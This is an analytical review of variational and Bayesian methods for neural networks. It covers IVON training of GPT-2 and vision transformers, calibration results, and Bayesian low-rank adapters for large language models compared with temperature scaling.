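Many individual estimates ĥ are negative, and a negative h + δ would not give a valid variance. The last term in the fourth step keeps h + δ positive. If x = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2 = ½ + ½(1 + x)², which is always at least ½.

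The fifth step divides by the curvature, as Newton's method does, whereas Adam divides by the square root of an average squared gradient. The variance is then computed from the same curvature, so σ needs no separate gradient steps. IVON is a better way to reach the mean-field optimum, but it doesn't change that optimum. For a Gaussian posterior, the variances still converge to it, and it underfits in the sum-of-weights example.

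### Starting width, clipping and scale

The starting curvature h₀ sets how wide the noise is when training begins. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with twelve values of h₀. The table shows five of them, with the initial standard deviations calculated from the sixth step for λ = 50,000.

| h₀ | Initial σ (calculated) | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
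| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

The run with the widest initial noise ended up guessing uniformly, and it had the lowest calibration error of all twelve. Every run used the same objective and optimiser, so the initial width alone made the difference between chance and 93% accuracy. Wide initial noise can't explain the 2021 transformer's chance accuracy on MNIST, because Cinquin started the noise at about 0.0009, narrower than any value in the table.

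Transformers also need clipping. For GPT-2, Shen and colleagues limited the quantity that multiplies α in the fifth step to between −0.001 and 0.001. With h₀ = 0.001, any running gradient larger in magnitude than about one millionth reaches that limit at the start of training. A gradient of length 0.1, spread evenly over 125 million weights, would have entries of about nine millionths. Many weights may therefore have moved by a fixed amount regardless of their curvature, with the gradient's sign setting only the direction. If so, the update on GPT-2 was less Newton-like than the formula suggests.

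The scale λ acts as an inverse temperature. Setting it above N gives a cold posterior with T = N/λ. Shen and colleagues mostly kept λ near N, but raised it when fine-tuning transformers on very small datasets, where this stabilised training. Wieczorek and colleagues raised it much further for the small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using λ = 3.5 million for 50,000 images, or T = 1/70. Their results are therefore evidence that a sharpened mean-field posterior can work on a transformer, but weaker evidence about the ordinary posterior, where T = 1. Lowering λ can also be useful. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) adjusts λ to control how much a language model explores during reinforcement learning.

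IVON can be unstable even with carefully chosen settings. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tested it on a network of 83 weights with 200 training points. After an exhaustive search over its settings, IVON still diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds.

### The GPT-2 results

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 49.2 billion tokens of web text, counting repeats. Each run took 100,000 steps with batches of 480 sequences and one weight sample per step.

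| Weights | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Gain in NLL per token (calculated) | Hours, AdamW | Hours, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 | not given | not given |

IVON reached a lower loss than AdamW at every size, with no sign of the collapse seen in 2021. The gains were small, about 1% of the loss or less, and IVON took around 20% longer to run at the two sizes with published times. Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings by grid search on a smaller model and gave each size its own learning rate. For AdamW, they used settings from earlier work and listed a single learning rate.

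The original paper reports no spread over repeated runs, but the later *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check. It trained the smallest model again with a similar setup and got 18.4 with AdamW and 18.0 with IVON. AdamW's score differed by 0.3 between the two papers, which is more than the original gap between AdamW and IVON, but IVON scored better in both.

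The perplexities in the table appear to come from the mean weights alone, because Shen and colleagues describe averaging over weight samples as a further improvement. Averaging helped only with more than about eight samples. A sampled network is usually a little worse than the mean network, and averaging the predictions of S sampled networks shrinks the random part of the error roughly in proportion to 1/S, so the first few samples may only offset this disadvantage. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) also found that, when fine-tuning adapters, averaging over four or fewer samples could give lower accuracy than using the mean weights.

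Lower perplexity can come from better-calibrated probabilities or from better guesses about the next word. Shen and colleagues do not report calibration error for GPT-2, and they do not compare the variationally trained model with a temperature-scaled AdamW model.

Daheim and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing gradient noise. In one run, starting halfway through training, they computed the gradient and curvature on a batch ten times the normal size after every ten steps, and used the result to correct the small-batch estimates. Perplexity dropped at once and ended at 17.4, against 18.0 for plain IVON, so noise was still limiting the variational model. But the correction mainly targets noise from small batches, which ordinary training also has, and tripling the batch size worked about as well for the same compute.

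### Did IVON reach the mean-field optimum?

A fair test of the optimisation explanation would change only the optimiser and keep the network, data and posterior family fixed. Shen and colleagues come closest to this with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where Bayes by Backprop and IVON started from the same posterior and neither used a cold posterior. Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1% accuracy, an NLL of 0.289 and an ECE of 0.053. IVON did better on all three, with 92.7% accuracy, an NLL of 0.219 and an ECE of 0.008, so optimisation clearly mattered in this experiment.

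However, IVON may have done well because it stopped far short of the optimum. Training took 200,000 steps with β₂ = 0.99999, so at the end the curvature estimate h still contained 13.5% of its starting value of 0.5. Unless the measured curvature was negative on average, this kept each weight's standard deviation below about 0.017, compared with 0.316 under the prior. Each weight then added at least 2.4 nats to the KL penalty, or about 650,000 nats for all 272,000 weights. Guessing uniformly on the 50,000 training images would have given a fit loss of only 115,000 nats and almost no penalty.

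By this rough calculation, the network that IVON found had a much worse ELBO than a network that ignores the images. This agrees with the theory of mean-field collapse and with the uniform guessing that followed the widest initial noise. IVON avoided the collapse because it widened its noise so slowly that training ended first. Bayes by Backprop may have done worse because its gradients were noisier, or because it got closer to an optimum that predicts badly. Comparing the ELBO that each method reached would help to distinguish these two explanations.

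GPT-2 differs because it had much more training data. Its settings also limited how much the noise could grow. After 100,000 steps, h retained 37% of its starting value, so no weight's standard deviation could exceed about 1.65 times its initial value, again barring negative curvature. The prior was about 32 times as wide as the initial noise, so the penalty for keeping the noise this narrow is about 2.5 nats per weight, or some 300 million nats for the smallest model. But reducing the loss from that of uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 2.9 nats gains about 8 billion nats per billion distinct training tokens. If λ counts tokens, the ELBO should favour a well-trained model by a wide margin.

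The GPT-2 result shows that treating weights as independent need not cause underfitting when data are plentiful. It doesn't show that a better optimiser would have fixed the 2021 transformers. The vision model among them had fewer than two training images per weight, whereas the smallest GPT-2 trained on almost 400 tokens per weight, counting repeats. The small BERT tested by Jordahn and colleagues is the more relevant comparison for scarce data, and with that model IVON did much worse than MAP training.

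### Flat minima

Noise in the weights can improve a network even if nobody uses the posterior for prediction. Averaging the loss over small independent noise gives approximately

E_q( loss(m + σε) ) ≈ loss(m) + ½ Σ_i σ_i² H_ii

where H_ii is the curvature of the loss for weight i. The second term penalises sharp minima, so training moves towards means around which the loss is flat. Flat minima often generalise better, and Shen and colleagues suggest this as a partial reason for their gains on images.

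Ghosh and colleagues studied a second way in which noise favours flatness. Gradient descent with learning rate ρ can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/ρ, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Noise lowers this limit. For a loss of ½cm² and S weight samples per step, the loss falls on average only if

c < (2/ρ) · m²/(m² + σ²/S)

When σ²/S equals m², the limit is half as high. A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of fixed width all ended in flatter regions and had higher test accuracy than with plain gradient descent. Since the width was fixed in advance, the gain cannot have come from learning which weights were uncertain.

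In these experiments, taking fewer weight samples per step made the gradients noisier and led to flatter solutions, but too much noise made training diverge. A moderate amount of noise was therefore useful, which complicates the view that noisy gradients held variational inference back.

Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning results also concern only the mean weights. On eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, IVON raised the average score of DeBERTaV3, a 440-million-weight relative of BERT, from 90.7 to 91.1. The original DeBERTaV3 paper reported an AdamW average of 91.4, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. The gain from IVON, if real, shows that it finds good mean weights, but does not show whether its variances are accurate.

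### Calibration of the image networks

The calibration results reported alongside GPT-2 are mostly for convolutional networks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.066 with AdamW, 0.038 with SGD, 0.035 with IVON's mean weights and 0.022 with predictions averaged over 64 weight samples. NLL was 1.018 with AdamW, 0.884 with the mean weights and 0.869 with the samples. The mean weights alone therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement in NLL over AdamW.

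Wieczorek and colleagues later applied temperature scaling to the mean weights of the same networks. This lowered the ECE to 0.013, less than with 64 samples, although the samples still gave a slightly lower NLL. On CIFAR-10, IVON's ECE of 0.008 was no better than Monte Carlo dropout's, but its NLL was lower (0.219 against 0.242).

Sampling could also make predictions worse. For a small recurrent network classifying IMDB film reviews, averaging over 64 samples raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568.

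### Calibration of transformers trained with IVON

In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) compared IVON with AdamW on pretrained transformers that take both images and text. They fine-tuned all the weights of ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 to answer questions about photographs (VQAv2), and did the same with the BEiT-3 models to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of images (NLVR2). The table gives the ECE. Dropout and the last IVON column each use 64 forward passes.

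| Model and task | AdamW | AdamW with dropout | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.019 |
| BEiT-3 base, VQAv2 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.062 | 0.029 |

The mean weights were calibrated about as badly as AdamW's or worse, but sampling from the posterior cut the calibration error by roughly half or more. Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of forward passes did as well on VQAv2 and better on NLVR2.

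IVON had a clearer advantage in ranking its answers by confidence. One measure of this is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with the most confident, while keeping its error rate at or below 1%. For BEiT-3 base on NLVR2, this share was 11.6% with AdamW, 16.0% with dropout and 22.2% with IVON samples. Both sampling methods used the averaged probability as the confidence. On VQAv2, the large model's shares were 32.2%, 34.5% and 36.0%, in the same order. Temperature scaling can't change the ranking when there are only two possible answers, as on NLVR2, so lowering confidence overall can't explain the gain there. Part of IVON's advantage could come from tuning, since the AdamW runs used published settings while IVON's learning rate and h₀ needed adjusting for these models.

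In June 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues added the comparison with temperature scaling, using the ViLT and BEiT-3 base models again along with two vision transformers. They also tested Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), a method that needs no sampling. The results in every column below come from networks trained with IVON.

| ECE | Mean weights | Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 4 samples | CVP |
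|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| BEiT-3 base, VQAv2 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.037 |

On NLVR2, temperature scaling easily beat four samples in both ECE and NLL (0.36 against 0.39). On CIFAR-100, the four samples were better on both, though only by 0.01 in NLL, and with a posterior at T = 1/100. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on VQAv2, probably because these models give each of 3,129 answers its own yes-or-no probability, and a temperature that lowers the loss over all the answers may not make the confidence in the top one better calibrated.

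CVP replaces repeated sampling with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every activation. For one input x with mean μ_x and variance v_x, multiplied by a weight with mean m and variance σ², the product has mean mμ_x and variance

(σ² + m²)v_x + σ²μ_x²

A linear layer adds up such terms. For a nonlinear function, CVP computes the output's mean and variance as if the input were Gaussian. Layer normalisation is harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the noisy activations, so CVP uses the expected value of the activations' variance instead. A CVP pass takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass.

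CVP had the best or joint-best NLL on all five transformer tasks, and it ranked answers better than four samples did. On NLVR2, it could answer 23.5% of questions at a 1% error rate, compared with 21.8% for four samples and 17.1% for the mean weights with or without temperature scaling.

These results depended partly on scaling factors fitted on held-out data, by which CVP multiplies the learned variances at several points in each network. For the logits of BEiT-3, the factor was above 100 on one task and below 0.1 on the other. Without any such fitting, the average ECE over these five tasks and ImageNet rose from 0.022 to 0.041. CVP also computes the attention weights from the means alone, ignoring the learned uncertainty in the query and key matrices, yet its predictions were at least as good as those from four samples that included this uncertainty.

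## Adapters on large language models: Bayesian fine-tuning against temperature scaling

Most people who fine-tune a large language model freeze its pretrained weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

h = W₀x + BAx

Matrix A turns the input x into r numbers, and matrix B turns these into a correction to the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank r of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Most recent Bayesian work on large language models puts a distribution over only these adapter weights.

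Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that fine-tuning suits Bayesian methods better than pretraining does. Pretraining uses so much data that little uncertainty about the weights should remain, and pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuning often uses a few thousand examples or fewer and leaves models overconfident. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also makes the Bayesian computation manageable, because it trains only about 6 million weights for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

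Adapters avoid some of the problems that affect whole networks. They have the same symmetry as query and key matrices, since replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A leaves their product unchanged. But at rank 8, the rotations among these changes have only 28 dimensions out of 65,536, so they can't explain much underfitting. The ratio of weights to data is a bigger concern. Independent weight noise should do the most damage when weights far outnumber training examples, and here there are six million weights and 640 examples.

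### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues fine-tune the adapter as usual and then apply linearised Laplace to it. If θ* denotes the trained adapter weights, F the Fisher information (which equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for this loss) and λ the prior precision, the approximate posterior is

q(θ) = N( θ*, (F + λI)⁻¹ )

and the logits for an input have the trained model's logits as their mean and J(F + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ as their covariance, where J holds their derivatives with respect to θ. The method uses a Kronecker factorisation of F. One of the two factors for each adapter matrix would be as large as the pretrained matrix itself, so Yang and colleagues store a low-rank version of it.

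They tested the method on Llama 2 with six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions. Winogrande asks which of two names fills a gap in a sentence. On its small version, with λ chosen using the evidence and no validation data, the method lowered the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60 and the ECE from 0.312 to 0.021, while accuracy barely changed.

A second experiment set aside 20% of the training data to fit a temperature and to choose λ for Laplace-LoRA.

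| Dataset | NLL, MAP | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace | ECE, MAP | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
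| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets, but on five of them a single temperature gave at least 85% of the same improvement. On the sixth, OpenBookQA, it gave a little under half. Laplace-LoRA's practical advantage is that it can work without held-out labels, which matters when there are only 640 examples and holding some out would shrink an already small training set.

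It also helped when the test questions differed from the training questions. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on computer science questions from the MMLU exam collection, NLL fell from 1.90 to 1.35. NLL also fell on health, engineering and law questions, but only to between 1.50 and 1.74, which is worse than the 1.39 from guessing uniformly among four answers.

### Variational adapters and a single noise scale

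*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares Laplace-LoRA with three newer methods in a shared code base. Some of the same researchers also developed ScalaBL, one of the three newer methods.

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A and trains B as ordinary weights:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ · ε)

Each entry of A has its own mean and standard deviation, and ε is standard normal noise. The prior on each entry is a standard Gaussian, and a factor β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Because B is fixed once training ends, the adapter is linear in its random weights. Sampling therefore avoids the error from multiplying two uncertain weights in the Laplace example, although the rest of the network is still nonlinear. Collapse to the prior should also do less harm than in a network trained from scratch, because a B near zero cancels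 the noise and restores the pretrained model.

ScalaBL puts r random numbers between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s_μ + s_σ · ε) A

At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight random numbers, compared with 32,768 for BLoB on a 4,096-wide input. Each of the eight scales one rank-one piece of the update, so all the weights in that piece vary together.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an already trained adapter. It takes the singular value decomposition B = U diag(s) Vᵀ and moves Vᵀ into A, which gives an equivalent adapter with B′ = U diag(s) and A′ = VᵀA. Every entry in row i of A′ then gets noise of standard deviation σ/s_i. Multiplying by B′ cancels the s_i, so the noise is equally strong in all r output directions and only σ is left to choose. A binary search finds the largest σ that keeps the NLL on a reference dataset within a relative tolerance of 0.003. Samplawski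 and colleagues used the training set as the reference. An adapter that has memorised its training set has an NLL close to zero there, so this rule may allow very little noise when the adapter is most overconfident.

### IVON and SWAG on adapters

In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 with the IVON optimiser instead of AdamW. IVON put an independent Gaussian on every entry of the LoRA matrices A and B. Sampling and the optimiser step made each training step less than 1% longer. The table gives averages over the same six datasets that Yang and colleagues used. SWA uses only the mean of SWAG's weight snapshots, as a single network.

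| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.3% | 0.202 | 2.01 |
| Laplace, Kronecker | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.68 |
| SWA | 77.2% | 0.131 | 0.73 |
| SWAG | 77.2% | 0.081 | 0.60 |
| IVON, mean weights | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |

IVON's mean weights had the highest accuracy. Sampling lowered accuracy by about one percentage point but improved calibration. IVON's NLL is high because of the two Winogrande datasets, where it was 2.25 and 2.16 even with sampling, compared with 0.69 for assigning 50% to each answer every time. On the other four datasets, its average NLL was 0.57, slightly better than SWAG's 0.59.

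SWA, which has no distribution over weights, gave over 90% of the NLL improvement that SWAG did. The AdamW adapters had evidently overfitted, and averaging snapshots undid most of the damage. Temperature scaling might have done so too, but Cong and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled network.

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, got a different result from the same two methods. On OpenBookQA, SWA raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.2% but worsened the NLL from 0.68 to 1.00. Sampling with SWAG then lowered the NLL to 0.60. Their ordinary adapters were much less overconfident than those of Cong and colleagues, with an ECE of 0.091 on this dataset against 0.191, so sampling mostly removed overconfidence that SWA had introduced. On CommonsenseQA, a single SWAG model still had a worse NLL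 than the ordinary adapter, 0.79 against 0.69. Onal and colleagues didn't compare with temperature scaling in these tests either.

### Dataset headroom

Samplawski and colleagues argue that results on the usual datasets are not very informative, because fine-tuning on them hardly changes what the model knows. They define a dataset's headroom as the difference in performance before and after fine-tuning. Their main experiments use Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and Qwen3-VL models, which also take images, with 2, 4 or 8 billion. Every adapter has rank 8 and trains for 5,000 steps, with four examples per step. Sampling methods average over ten samples, and all results are means over four random seeds.

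| Dataset | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | NLL, pretrained | NLL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SLAKE | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |
| MathVerse | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

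ARC-Challenge may have no headroom at all, because the detailed results give a fine-tuned accuracy of 0.912, the same as before fine-tuning.

The Circuit Logic task is to give the true-or-false output of a circuit drawn in text characters. The pretrained model's accuracy of 0.387 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing between two answers. In a later test, several fine-tuned models scored exactly 0.613 on these circuits with no variation between seeds, as they would by always giving the more common answer. The pretrained model probably always gave the other answer, which would score 0.387. The fairer starting point is therefore 0.613, which leaves less room for improvement than the 0.387 in the table.

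On Winogrande, SLAKE and MathVerse, fine-tuning raised accuracy but made the predicted probabilities worse, as measured by NLL. This left a lot of overconfidence for any calibration method to remove.

### OpenBookQA and the strength of the model

OpenBookQA has about 5,000 training questions on elementary science, plus 500 for validation and 500 for testing. On this dataset, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size.

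| NLL on OpenBookQA | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 1.213 | 0.637 | 0.613 | 0.350 | 0.281 |
| MLE, temperature-scaled | 0.782 | 0.506 | 0.292 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| BLoB | 0.741 | 0.506 | 0.294 | 0.217 | 0.159 |
| ScalaBL | 0.785 | 0.541 | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.134 |
| TFB | 0.909 | 0.535 | 0.429 | 0.268 | 0.188 |
| Laplace | 0.925 | 0.516 | 0.312 | 0.245 | 0.276 |

Scaling with a single temperature beat TFB at all five model sizes and came within 0.004 of BLoB at all but the smallest. The ECE results were similar. For the 8-billion-weight model, ECE was 0.056 with MLE, 0.041 with TFB, and 0.033 with either temperature scaling or BLoB. ScalaBL had a small advantage at 4 billion weights and above.

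On ARC-Challenge, BLoB's advantage over temperature scaling depended on model size. Its NLL was lower by 0.158 at 0.6 billion weights and by about 0.02 at the next three sizes, but higher by 0.042 at 14 billion. BLoB thus helped the least accurate model most, since the smallest model answered 60% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and the largest 94%.

Laplace-LoRA did much worse on ARC-Challenge than it had with Llama 2. On the largest model, its accuracy was 0.901, its ECE was 0.457, and its NLL was 0.851, worse than the unscaled MLE adapter's 0.544. A model that is right 90% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 10 points, so nearly all of the calibration error is underconfidence, and the average confidence must have been around 45%. A prior precision that is far too low would produce this result, though Samplawski and colleagues don't test that explanation.

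### Training-set size on Winogrande

Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes and a shared test set, so the amount of training data can vary while the task stays fixed. The results below are for the 8-billion-weight model.

| NLL on Winogrande | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| MLE, temperature-scaled | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
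| Ensemble of 10 | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Laplace | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |

With 10,234 examples, every method came within 0.03 of MLE. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. That is clearly true relative to MLE, but not relative to temperature scaling, which had the lowest NLL in the table at the two smallest training set sizes. The Bayesian methods had their largest advantage over it at 2,558 examples.

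The results with 160 examples are poor in absolute terms. BLoB and ScalaBL did worse than uniform guessing, which scores 0.693. The MLE adapter was right 71.7% of the time, and no method matched the 0.60 that a model with that accuracy would score by always giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.717.

Samplawski and colleagues gave the temperature baseline an advantage by fitting it on 30,164 validation questions, far more than someone with only 160 labelled examples, the size of the smallest training set, would have. But these questions came from a part of Winogrande's largest training set that none of the smaller ones include, and they seem to differ from the test questions. With 10,234 training examples, temperature scaling made the test NLL worse at all five model sizes. A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged, so a temperature fitted well on similar questions should almost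 never do worse than that. If the validation questions were easier than the test questions, the fitted temperatures would have been too low and the scaled models still overconfident. On a better-matched validation set, temperature scaling might have closed the gap at 2,558 examples too.

The number of training steps also confounds the comparison. All runs saw 20,000 examples, counting repeats, or about 125 passes over the smallest training set and two over the largest. Much of the overconfidence with little data must come from this repetition, and stopping earlier might have prevented it with less computation than inferring any distribution over the weights.

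### Low calibration error from adapters that learned nothing

On the smallest model, BLoB had some of the best calibration scores on Winogrande. With 640 training examples, its ECE was 0.016, compared with 0.401 for MLE and 0.135 for MLE with temperature scaling. Its NLL was 0.694, compared with 3.978 and 0.726. But its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 57.4% for MLE, and it gave each of the two answers a probability of about one half.

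ScalaBL did the same on the model with 1.7 billion weights. With 2,558 training examples, it had the lowest ECE of all the methods (0.035), but its accuracy was only 50.2%, compared with 62.3% for MLE. Limiting the method to eight random numbers per matrix therefore doesn't prevent the failure.

This resembles the collapse of small networks trained by variational inference, and the cause may again be that the data contain little information. Moving from uniform guessing to perfect predictions on 640 two-way questions raises the log-likelihood by 640 × ln 2, or about 444 nats. A full-strength KL penalty on tens of thousands of random weights per matrix could easily exceed that, so the result depends on β. For ScalaBL, which has far fewer random numbers, noisy training is another possible cause. In models with 4 billion or more weights, both methods learned the task.

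### What one temperature can correct

For two-way predictions, linearised Laplace in effect gives each input its own temperature, which depends on the variance v of its logit:

T(x) = √(1 + πv/8)

When v is the same for every input, this is temperature scaling. A distribution over the adapter can do better only if v differs between inputs and is larger for those the model is more likely to get wrong.

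More data also make v smaller. Suppose v is 10 for a typical question after 160 training examples, so T(x) is 2.2. If v is inversely proportional to the number of examples, it falls to about 0.16 after 10,234 examples, and T(x) falls to 1.03. Averaging then barely changes the predictions. A strong pretrained model also makes v smaller, because all plausible adapters agree on questions the model could already answer. Any remaining overconfidence comes from training too long on the same examples. It affects most inputs in the same direction, so a single temperature can remove most of it.

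The results on tests with images mostly fit this account. SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about medical scans, MMStar and MathVerse test visual and mathematical reasoning, and SymbolicRegressionQA tests whether a model can identify which of four equations produced a plotted curve. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| NLL | SLAKE | MMStar | MathVerse | SymbolicRegressionQA |
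|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.980 | 4.291 | 4.757 | 0.092 |
| MLE, temperature-scaled | 0.270 | 0.962 | 1.136 | 0.090 |
| BLoB | 0.276 | 1.246 | 1.218 | 0.102 |
| ScalaBL | 0.265 | 0.964 | 1.072 | 0.141 |
| TFB | 0.582 | 3.146 | 3.180 | 0.091 |
| Laplace | 0.320 | 1.027 | 1.107 | 0.093 |

Across three model sizes and four datasets, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than TFB in all 12 cases, than BLoB in 10, and than ScalaBL in six. SymbolicRegressionQA has a lot of headroom, but it also has 10,000 training examples, and MLE was already well calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.016. The Bayesian methods brought no real gain on that dataset, so headroom alone doesn't make a distribution over weights useful.

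On MathVerse, which has only 1,465 training examples, ScalaBL also improved accuracy, from 51.3% with MLE to 58.4%. BLoB reached 56.9% and an ensemble of ten reached 57.1%. Laplace and TFB, which add uncertainty to an already trained adapter, did not improve accuracy (51.2% and 50.3%). The gain therefore seems to come from training under noise or from averaging separately trained adapters. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, but other ways of preventing overfitting might.

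### New subjects, new notation and noisy scans

Samplawski and colleagues also tested adapters trained on OpenBookQA against five MMLU subjects. For each of the three larger models, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace on four of the five subjects. On physics with the 8-billion-weight model, its NLL was 0.965, compared with 0.992 for Laplace, 1.039 for ScalaBL and 1.215 for BLoB. Results were mixed for the two smaller models, as the explanation implies for models that have learned less.

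Circuit Logic provides a stronger shift, because the same problem can appear as a circuit or as a logical formula. When the 8-billion-weight model was trained on formulas and tested on circuits, its accuracy was 74.0% with BLoB and 64.5% with MLE. BLoB's NLL was 0.583, against 0.624 for MLE and 0.625 for MLE with temperature scaling. With the 4-billion-weight model, temperature scaling raised the NLL from 0.773 to 0.848. The adapters were well calibrated on formulas, so a temperature fitted there couldn't correct overconfidence that appeared only on circuits. BLoB's NLL with the 4-billion-weight model was 0.676, but with a standard deviation of 0.146 across seeds. But BLoB was less accurate than MLE, at 66.4% against 78.4%, when the 1.7-billion-weight model was trained on circuits and tested on formulas.

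To test a shift in images, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the SLAKE scans, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy and NLL worsened for all methods as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, MLE and MAP remained confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace were much more uncertain about theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive. However, high entropy on mistakes is a weak test of a Bayesian method, because lowering confidence on every input also produces it.

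### Active learning

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA and repeatedly trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 random unlabelled questions and added the top ten to the training set. MLE, MAP and temperature scaling picked the questions with the highest predictive entropy. The Bayesian methods used a score called BALD:

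BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the sampled predictions

The BALD score is high when sampled networks confidently disagree. It is 0.37 nats when two sampled networks give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but zero when both give it 0.5. A single network can't distinguish these cases at any temperature.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower NLL than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's few random dimensions act as a regulariser, and that Laplace estimates curvature poorly from so few examples.

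This is the most favourable result for Bayesian adapters in the benchmark, but this could be because the Bayesian methods chose more informative questions, because they overfitted less on a few dozen examples, or both. Training every kind of adapter on the same chosen questions would separate the two effects.

### Costs

Temperature scaling needs one pass through the model per prediction. The sampling methods run ten passes in sequence, so they take much longer but need no more memory than a single adapter. Training usually took 5 to 20 minutes, and an ensemble repeats it for each member.

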